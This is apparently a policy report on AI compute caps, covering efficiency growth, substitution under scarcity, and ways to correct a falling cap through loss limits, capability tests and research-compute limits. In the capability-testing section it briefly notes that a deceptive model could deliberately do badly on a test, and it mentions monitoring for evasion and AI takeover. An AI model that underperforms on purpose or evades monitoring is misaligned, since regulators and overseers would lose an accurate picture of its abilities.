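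If they are right, an index based on loss would have understated capability gains and then overstated them within a few years. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index would have hardly moved, so the regulator would have left the cap too high. In 2026, it would have risen much faster than before while capability continued on its earlier trend, so the regulator could have cut the cap by more than the models' abilities justified.

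## How far developers substitute when compute is scarce

No compute cap is in force, so the evidence on how strongly developers would respond to one comes from situations that only partly resemble a cap.

### Limits on fishing effort

The closest legal parallel is fishing regulation. Governments have long protected fish stocks by restricting inputs, such as the number of boats, their engine power or the days they may spend at sea. Owners respond by fitting better sonar, satellite navigation and nets, so a day at sea yields more fish. Fisheries scientists call this technological creep, and *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (Palomares and Pauly, 2019) collects published estimates of it.

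Suppose each boat's catching power grows by 3% a year. After ten years, a fleet limited to the same number of days can catch as much as it originally could with 34% more days, and after twenty years, as much as with 81% more. A manager who counts only days would see no change in fishing effort. To keep the fleet's total catching power constant, the manager would have to cut the permitted days by about 3% every year.

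Fishing limits are legally similar to a compute cap, since both restrict an input that officials can count and leave boat owners or developers free to improve everything else. But fishing technology improves far more slowly than AI, and managers can also limit the catch itself. The response to a fishing limit is also hard to measure. Boat owners would have bought satellite navigation anyway, so not all of the growth in catching power under a limit is due to the limit.

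### Chinese developers under export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, 11 times as many.

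Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's compute saving over Llama 3.1 came from its mixture-of-experts design, since the two models trained on nearly the same amount of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed-recipe index that tracks architecture would have counted the gain from DeepSeek's design.

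DeepSeek made other changes that save chip time or memory without reducing the FLOP count. It did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, and it redesigned the attention mechanism (the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones) to need less memory. These changes help a company that is short of chips but would do little for one with plenty of chips and a limit on FLOP. The best-known response to scarce compute is therefore weak evidence about the inputs that the index would miss.

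It is also unclear how much of the saving was a response to scarcity. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company lacked chips, not money, which suggests that the controls did limit its compute. But researchers at Google had built large mixture-of-experts models years earlier without a shortage. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model using the same FLOP per token. Meta had chosen a conventional design because it was easier to train reliably, so the elevenfold ratio compares DeepSeek with an unusually cautious design. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's published figures.

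The gap between the best Chinese and American models can't settle the question either. Export controls are harsher than a training cap in one respect, because they also leave Chinese companies with fewer chips for experiments and for serving users. These companies therefore can't easily make up for less training with more inference, as a developer under a cap could. On the other hand, Chinese developers can learn from the outputs of stronger American models, which nobody could build if a cap applied everywhere. A better test would compare how quickly Chinese and American companies adopted compute-saving methods before and after 2022, but most American companies publish too little about how they train their models.

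### Innovations that needed little compute

A cap would restrain capability less if researchers could keep inventing better methods with small experiments. In the MIRI study *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used in the experiments described in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

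The compute requirements were often tiny. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/25,000 of MIRI's proposed cap. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they produced the same results as an existing method more efficiently and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these did need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

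Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various limits. Limiting total operations to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. These limits are much stricter than a cap on each training run because they apply to everything a research group computes in a given period.

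The FLOP used in experiments, however, rose 2.5-fold a year (plausible range 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that needed more than negligible compute. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on each run might still not obstruct a typical project, since a project's total covers many separate runs.

Barnett's method could underestimate or overestimate how much compute research needs. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and later researchers often spend much more compute checking that a method works in large models. But the researchers in the catalogue mostly had plenty of compute and little reason to use less. Under a cap, they might run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods suited to small models. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that useful research would continue under a cap, but it doesn't measure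 how far researchers would adapt.

Barnett left out post-training. Many of the 36 innovations changed the architecture or the training algorithm, so a fixed-recipe index would count them. The study mainly gives a regulator reason to expect that the index would keep rising and the cap would have to keep falling.

### Gains that depend on scale

An innovation discovered in a small experiment may help much only in a large training run. Sanderson and colleagues call such advances compute-dependent, and those that help at any scale compute-independent. They tested several advances on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

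| Change to the model | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (mark each token's position) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
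| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers could keep improving their models even if compute were frozen. The results support this for small models, but they don't show that any gain is independent of scale. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The last two methods slowed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, so the experiment never reached a scale where they clearly helped. Their scores in the larger model also seem inconsistent with the losses reported for the same runs, which were lower than the unmodified model's. Each run lasted only about a twelfth of the usual training time, and a method that speeds up early learning may matter less by the end.

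Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give better evidence because they cover a wider range of compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, reaching about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. Moving from an early Transformer to a modern one saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size, as did replacing a simple training algorithm with Adam, today's standard. Under a falling cap, developers would keep these constant savings but gradually lose some of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

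These studies cover methods that developers chose while their budgets grew every year. If the next cap is certain to be lower, researchers have reason to drop methods that help only in very large runs. Sanderson and colleagues expect research to move towards compute-independent methods if compute stops growing. The past share of scale-dependent gains may therefore overstate how much developers would depend on large runs after a few years under a cap.

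### Compute and researchers' labour

The only direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution for AI companies concern research labour and the compute used for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose while compute became much cheaper, and the companies used more compute per employee. From the size of that response, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per employee.

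Their other estimate, close to zero, comes from counting experiments instead of FLOP. As the largest models grow, a company needs more compute to run the same number of experiments near their size. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not replace them with labour.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models is the same for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate near zero could therefore be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is less affected by this problem, but it may reflect the general growth of training compute instead of companies' response to prices. More than a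 year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treated a bottleneck in experimental compute as an open possibility and left it out of its main model.

Neither number describes a training run. Research labour and experiments produce better methods, whereas a cap limits the compute used to apply those methods in one model. A cap can even make research easier while it restricts training, if researchers need experiments close to full scale. A company with 10²⁶ FLOP for research can run one experiment the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP model, or 100 experiments the size of the largest model allowed under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

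Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that lies between the two estimates:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. A company that lost half its research compute would need 1.8 times as much labour to maintain its rate of progress, and one that lost nine-tenths would need 6.6 times as much. A cap on individual runs might instead increase research compute. At OpenAI's reported ratio in 2024, moving all training compute into experiments would have multiplied research compute by four. The formula implies that software progress would then be 4^0.45, or nearly 1.9, times as fast. A real company would still train models and would move only part of its compute, but even that could make the efficiency index rise faster after a cap than before it.

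Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half.

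The disagreement matters for designing a cap. If Tadepalli is right, research compute is a major driver of efficiency, and a cap that applies only to training runs wouldn't restrict research compute. The evidence for the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

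### Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain

A regulator can start from the rate at which efficiency grows without a cap, although that rate doesn't reflect the extra effort developers would make under one. The usual estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and leaves out most of what developers have since gained from post-training.

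Benchmark scores suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls much faster. This can be measured by tracking the least compute any model has used so far to reach each of several scores on a general index of ability. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median rate of decline is about 16-fold a year, and one weighted average is close to 60-fold. The table shows how a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall if a regulator lowered it at each rate.

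| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At the highest rate, the cap would drop in two years to less than a thirtieth of the threshold at which MIRI's treaty would require permission.

The high figures are uncertain because the rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some came from only two models a few weeks apart. Critics suspected that the average depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for what they could do and so made later models look efficient. Removing both lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. This answers much of the objection, but newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them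 to the tests.

Inference spending causes a more serious distortion, because many of the later models reach an old score with less training compute but more tokens. Suppose the training compute needed for a score falls 16-fold in a year, but longer answers alone would have allowed a fourfold cut with the old methods. Training methods have then improved only fourfold. A regulator worried about capability from any source should still use the factor of 16 if developers can afford the extra tokens. The smaller factor might be more appropriate for capabilities that people would use millions of times a day, because of the cost of inference.

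These rates also describe catching up, in which developers use less compute to repeat what someone else has already done with more. A regulator trying to hold capability at a fixed level needs to know how fast this happens. But the developers who caught up between 2023 and 2025 could copy the methods of larger models and train on their outputs. A cap on everyone would make that help scarcer, so the rate would probably fall. The older estimates may instead be too low, since Cotra and Denain found in 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining had accelerated.

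### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Estimates of efficiency need reliable figures for training compute, which the leading companies usually keep secret. On 4 December, McCandlish posted on X that most of the year's Claude models were below 10²⁶ FLOP, which showed that outsiders had been guessing too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

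Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, had previously estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. Such estimates start from the price of using a model and rely on guesses about the company's profit margin and how fully it uses its chips. Nesov now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which by the rule of thumb for training compute lowers the estimate about fourfold, to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

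The writer Ethan Mollick had made a similar mistake earlier, when he assumed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a 10²⁶ FLOP model. In 2025, Anthropic told him that it was not and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company expected its future models to be much bigger.

An error of this size can distort a measured trend. Suppose researchers find that efficiency has risen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year, and then learn that the newest models used only a quarter of the compute they had assumed. The true gain is 36-fold, or sixfold a year. A regulator with access to developers' records could avoid this mistake once a cap took effect, but would still have to use published data to set the first cap and its expected rate of decline.

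According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss very capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside existing rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

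Anthropic chose small training runs even though it could have paid for larger ones. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore not have been binding for most of its models. The disclosure shows how much a developer can achieve with a moderate training run when chips are plentiful, and a recipe copied from Anthropic in 2026 would already include many of the gains that an index with an older base year would miss.

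McCandlish's statement also doesn't show that Anthropic could do without large runs, because it covers only most of the year's models. Nesov thinks that the largest, such as Claude Fable 5.0, probably used more compute, and smaller models may have learned from these larger ones. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that training methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Matching it today would then take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap. If the cap stayed at 10²⁴ and efficiency kept rising threefold a year, developers could lawfully build such a model in a little over four years, or in about 20 months if efficiency rose 16-fold a year.

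## Measuring the bias and correcting the cap

The gap between four years and 20 months comes from two estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and a regulator would have to choose between such estimates each time it lowered the cap. The regulator could also count more of what developers do, or limit something other than the compute in each training run. Nobody has tried any of these corrections on developers under a cap. Several of the proposals followed an open letter of July 2026. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, which asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

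### Counting more computation

One option is to widen the definition of training compute. Heim and Koessler quote a recital of the EU's AI Act that would count all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including synthetic data generation. To enforce a cap on that total, a regulator would need records of every job a developer runs and a rule for dividing shared computation, such as training a teacher model, among the models that benefit from it.

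Counting more kinds of compute toward the cap would restrain substitutes that use a lot of it, such as a large teacher model trained for one student, but would hardly affect text written by people or substitutes that use little compute. If filters and a small rewriting model add 3% to total compute and double the effective compute from each FLOP, counting them reduces the developer's gain only from a factor of 2 to 1.94.

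Reinforcement learning is already counted, but it may become harder to inspect. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a project that used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a worldwide network of computers that anyone could join. The project used about four times as much compute for inference as for training, and an inspector would have had to collect records from many owners. Inference after release raises a different problem, because a regulator has to approve a training run before anyone knows how much people will use the model.

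### Measuring with the recipe free

A regulator could address the bias directly by estimating the least compute needed to reach the target when developers can choose every other input. This would give it two estimates of efficiency, one using the fixed base-year recipe and one using the freely chosen recipe. For example, if the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency grows threefold a year under the fixed recipe and sixfold under the freely chosen one, the geometric mean of the two gains is √(3 × 6), or about 4.24.

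| | Cap using the fixed recipe (FLOP) | Cap using the geometric mean (FLOP) | Cap using the free recipe (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years, the highest and lowest caps differ eightfold. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year and the regulator used the fixed recipe, the largest lawful run delivers 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, eight times the intended amount. If efficiency has grown only threefold a year and the regulator used the free recipe, the run delivers an eighth of the intended amount. With the geometric mean, the regulator would be wrong by a factor of 2.8 in either case. The geometric mean therefore minimizes the worst proportional error when the regulator can't tell which estimate is closer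 to the truth.

Averaging is better justified in the Fisher index, whose two components tend to err in opposite directions. Here, averaging makes sense only because the search for the best recipe is imperfect. If the search were perfect, the free estimate would be correct, and averaging it with the fixed one would bring back half the bias on a logarithmic scale.

The free estimate could be too low, because an untried recipe might reach the target with less training compute than the models that have already reached it. The estimate would be too high if developers had tuned their models to the regulator's tests or let them write more tokens than the base-year recipe allowed. It would also be too high if the regulator had searched less thoroughly in the base year, because some of the later "gain" would come from methods that were already available then.

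Data for the free estimate could come from developers' inspected runs, or from teams the regulator pays to reach the target with as little compute as possible. Four trial runs of 10²², 3 × 10²², 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP would together cost less than half a million dollars, based on MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. A thorough search would take far more runs. Li and colleagues needed 416 experiments just to compare ways of choosing training text.

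A cheaper method would be to adopt developers' newest recipe as the base each year, as the chained CPI does with spending weights. But the regulator would have to measure the improvement from changing recipes. If the old recipe needs 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of the year and the new one needs 1.7 × 10²³, starting again with the new recipe omits a factor of 2. The BLS made a similar mistake with televisions when it added better sets to its sample without comparing them with the old ones. A regulator could avoid this mistake by training models with both recipes in the same year and multiplying the index by the ratio of the compute they need.

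Even with a perfect index, a cap becomes too high between updates as efficiency grows. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a cap updated once a year will be six times too high just before each update, compared with at most 1.35 times for a cap updated every two months. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators review thresholds at least every couple of months.

Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation, at least for now. They say researchers haven't agreed on which test to use, when to run it, or which ways of prompting a model to allow. Outsiders would need confidential information to check the result, and publishing it could reveal a company's methods to rivals. These problems would affect both the fixed and the free estimate. Heim and Koessler think the measure could eventually become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if researchers standardise it. However,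 they were discussing thresholds that select models for closer study, where an outdated number does less harm than in a cap. A regulator that refuses to estimate efficiency and leaves the cap alone is in effect assuming that efficiency doesn't grow, which is almost certainly wrong.

### Combining training and inference

Neither estimate deals with a developer that makes up for less training by spending more on each answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a measure that includes both:

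combined compute = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b determine how much extra inference makes up for a given cut in training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and don't estimate the weights, but exchange rates from earlier studies imply some values. The table shows how much training compute a developer could use if it started at 10²⁴ FLOP and then increased its inference compute per answer tenfold, with the combined measure held constant.

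| Source of the exchange rate | b ÷ a | Training compute allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, weaker play | 0.62 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Programming, few answers checked | 0.69 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Science questions in GPQA Diamond | 0.87 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Hex, near-perfect play | 1.44 | 3.6 × 10²² |

The highest result is more than six times the lowest, so no single pair of weights would suit every task. The formula also uses a fixed exchange rate at all scales, which amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 1. It therefore implies that enough inference could replace almost any amount of training, but the evidence suggests that inference can replace training only over a few orders of magnitude. A regulator could use the formula within the tested range and set a separate limit on training.

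It is also hard to decide which inference to count. Counting the total over a model's lifetime would make a popular translation service look more capable than a rarely used hacking tool. Compute per answer is a closer measure of capability, but a company can limit it only on its own servers. Once people can download a model, they can let it reason for as long as they like. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that heavy inference often needs rented computers, so a government could require cloud companies to identify their customers, although smaller distilled models make this less effective.

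The combined measure would account for inference but not for better data or training methods. Two developers with the same training and inference compute would get the same score even if one had much better data. The regulator would still need an efficiency index to account for improvements in data and training methods.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A regulator could measure the resulting model instead of estimating the effect of each input. Pachocki proposed doing this with pretraining loss. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects models to gain transformative new capabilities when OpenAI's measure of loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross a limit based on loss "and other measurements" until they had met a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring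 a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

A limit on loss would cover better architecture, cleaner text, rephrased text and distillation during pretraining, because it depends only on how well the finished base model predicts text. It would not restrict reinforcement learning or inference. It could even permit a smaller model that has a higher loss but solves more problems because its size lets it make more attempts. Ivanov estimates that if the trend in open models applied to the leading companies, capping loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, which might still be better than doing nothing.

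Comparing loss across companies is difficult because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text. One cuts it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200, and the other into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 210. The second company's model has the lower loss per token but predicts the text less well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would be closer to a simple per-token limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that this was easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would correct for it, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily create a shared test set.

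A company could also raise its loss without making its model much less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything so obvious. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Auditors could read the training code, or briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops sharply.

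*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that even when loss is measured honestly, the model with the lower loss isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 55% to the right answer on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It picks the right answer every time, and its average loss is 0.60. Another model assigns 99% to the right answer on eight questions and 40% on the other two. It gets two wrong, but its average loss is only 0.19 because its probabilities on the other eight are so high. A regulator would therefore need to test both what models can do and how well they predict text.

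Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who is unsure that loss is the right measure for slowing AI development but considers it much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. A limit on loss would at least account for efficiency gains in pretraining, which a fixed compute cap does not.

### Testing what models can do

Kaplan wants to include gains that a limit on loss would not capture. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In principle, a capability test can detect an improvement from any source, including better text or longer reasoning. But the testers have to give the model enough tokens and good enough tools, or they will underestimate what users can do with it.

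MIRI preferred a cap on FLOP because no one can test a model until a developer has trained it. Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts still highly unreliable. They also note that testers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a company, or a deceptive model, could deliberately do badly on a test.

A regulator could reduce the timing problem by checking at several stages. It would approve a run based on its planned FLOP, measure the loss during pretraining, and test the model's abilities before and after reinforcement learning. Kaplan says that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a surprisingly low loss could justify stopping a run early. A dangerous ability could still appear between two checks, and someone could steal a partly trained model. These checks would therefore work better alongside a FLOP cap than as a replacement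 for one.

The scores have no natural scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares ECI with IQ and argues that the intervals on ECI's scale depend on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, which makes it hard to tell whether progress is speeding up. This problem matters less for the efficiency index, because the regulator can choose one score as the target and measure how much compute it takes to reach it. The tests that make up the score still matter, since a model can improve on them without improving at the abilities that worry the regulator.

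Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure, so good tests may also be getting harder to make. If a regulator kept using its base-year tests, every new model might get nearly full marks, and the regulator would no longer be able to tell how far the models had improved.

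Measuring how much AI speeds up research depends heavily on company records. Anthropic redacted information from METR's assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even the researchers who saw the full evidence remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data. That would help a regulator verify the figures, but it wouldn't settle how to interpret them.

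### An allowance for missing gains

If the regulator knows that its index misses something but can't measure how much, it could apply a stated allowance, much as some politicians wanted to do with "CPI minus X":

next cap = base cap ÷ (fixed-recipe index × allowance)

With a fixed-recipe index of 3 and an allowance of 1.5, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 2.2 × 10²³. This method requires no new data and roughly covers every unmeasured input. But as with "CPI minus X", someone has to choose the allowance and defend it, so a regulator might do better to announce in advance how it will calculate the figure.

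The regulator could calculate the allowance from tests of the previous year's models. Suppose the best model trained under a cap of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP performs as well as base-year methods would have done with 2 × 10²⁴. The regulator intended the cap to be equivalent to 10²⁴, so it missed a factor of 2 and should set the allowance at 2. For the comparison, it could use models that developers trained before the cap, so it would not have to exceed the cap itself.

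The regulator would also have to judge whether the missing gain will continue. A one-time gain, such as the one from old teachers, needs the same allowance every year. If text filters improve by 50% a year, the allowance has to grow from 1.5 to 2.25 and then to about 3.4.

An allowance based on past models always comes late. Lowering the cap can stop developers from training more models that are too capable, but the existing ones remain, and people may already have downloaded them. The Boskin Commission faced a milder version of this problem, since Congress could have reduced future benefits to recover past overpayments. The delay is a reason to begin with an estimated allowance above 1 and revise it as test results come in.

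### Limiting compute for research

A regulator could try to slow the growth of efficiency instead of measuring it more accurately. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes limiting the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would apply this limit to experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training, and using models internally for any of this work. The limit would therefore cover much of the work that a cap on each training run does not restrict.

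Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company logs each job on its chips, including who ran it and how long it took. AI systems and human reviewers classify the jobs, and the company publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor then checks these figures. The company also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research. In one made-up example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises customer use from 19% to 51%. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could defeat the basic method, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

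The plan would slow AI development only temporarily. In the post introducing it on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra year to agree on something more lasting. A cap on research's share of compute also still lets the amount of research compute grow. If a company cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute while its total compute grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to the original level in a little over a year.

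A limit on research compute could nevertheless make a falling cap much easier to set. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of a constant total would slow software progress to about 52% of its previous rate, by the formula Tadepalli used for research output. In the bracketing example, the yearly gain would fall from threefold to 1.8-fold with the fixed recipe and from sixfold to 2.5-fold with the free one. After three years, the two caps would differ by a factor of 3 instead of 8. This assumes the formula holds for such a large cut, research labour stays the same, and all kinds of improvement slow equally. Gains from data written by people would probably slow less.

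Inference for customers would remain unrestricted and might become cheaper, since companies would need another use for the chips they took away from research. They could still buy text from suppliers, and small computing jobs might escape scrutiny. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that activities requiring little computation matter little to the classification. That is reasonable if the aim is to account for most of a company's chips, but a regulator correcting a training cap couldn't ignore text filtering, because a good filter uses a small fraction of training compute and can make each FLOP several times as productive.

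Lifland and colleagues would combine limits on compute use with capability tests. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It would publish nearly all code and results from the safety research, which would discourage it from using that compute to improve capabilities. The government would adjust the percentages according to a capability index that included some private tests. This doesn't require a precise estimate of efficiency, because the government could respond directly if models improved too quickly.

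They also suggest restricting the AI systems that do research, for instance by making companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate limits on research compute as similar to such delays or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a compute limit slows research immediately and a delay has longer-term benefits.

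### Unused progress

Researchers can keep improving their methods even if nobody is allowed to use them in a large training run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang" and warns that capability could jump when large runs resume, or that another country could steal the unused methods. A cap that falls as efficiency rises would create such an overhang by design. After three years of sixfold annual gains, developers whose government left the agreement and allowed runs of 10²⁴ FLOP again could use 216 times as much effective compute as the original cap permitted.

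MIRI's proposed ban on research addresses this problem most directly. A limit on research compute would reduce it, but would leave companies with chips they could quickly move back to research, which Larsen and colleagues call a compute overhang. They argue that nearly every way of slowing AI has a similar drawback, and that a temporary limit is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments might also lift a limit gradually or keep it permanently. These replies are persuasive if most developers obey the rules, but weaker if one country can easily leave, because a better index would then give it more to gain by leaving.

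### Correcting too far

A cap that is too low would block harmless work. Under the lowest cap in the bracketing example, 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a developer could train a billion-parameter model on about 770 billion tokens, compared with about 6.2 trillion under the highest, 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. That difference could determine whether a university can train its own model for translation or medical records, even though neither model would worry the regulator.

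Heim and Koessler treat efficiency growth as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall to keep risk constant. Society may learn to defend itself against a given level of capability, and the regulator could then lower the threshold more slowly or even raise it. This argument assumes that the regulator has measured efficiency correctly. If a fixed-recipe index misses half the gain, lowering the cap more slowly than the index rises would add to the error.

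Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than allow work that advances capabilities. Under their classification, a company could still use its remaining compute for narrow safety research and product development. A regulator could similarly exempt narrow models from the lowest caps after inspecting their data and testing them for dangerous abilities. These exemptions would take up inspectors' time. A developer could also train an exempt model further for another purpose, so the regulator would have to count that later training as well.

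A cap that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. If the cap is too low, the regulator can raise it and developers can then train the blocked models, although users will have lost the benefit of those models in the meantime. If the cap is too high, people who don't intend to delete a dangerous model may already have it by the time the regulator lowers the cap. The regulator therefore has reason to choose a cap below the geometric mean when it suspects that developers are close to a dangerous capability, and to accept a higher cap when the models it allows are well understood.
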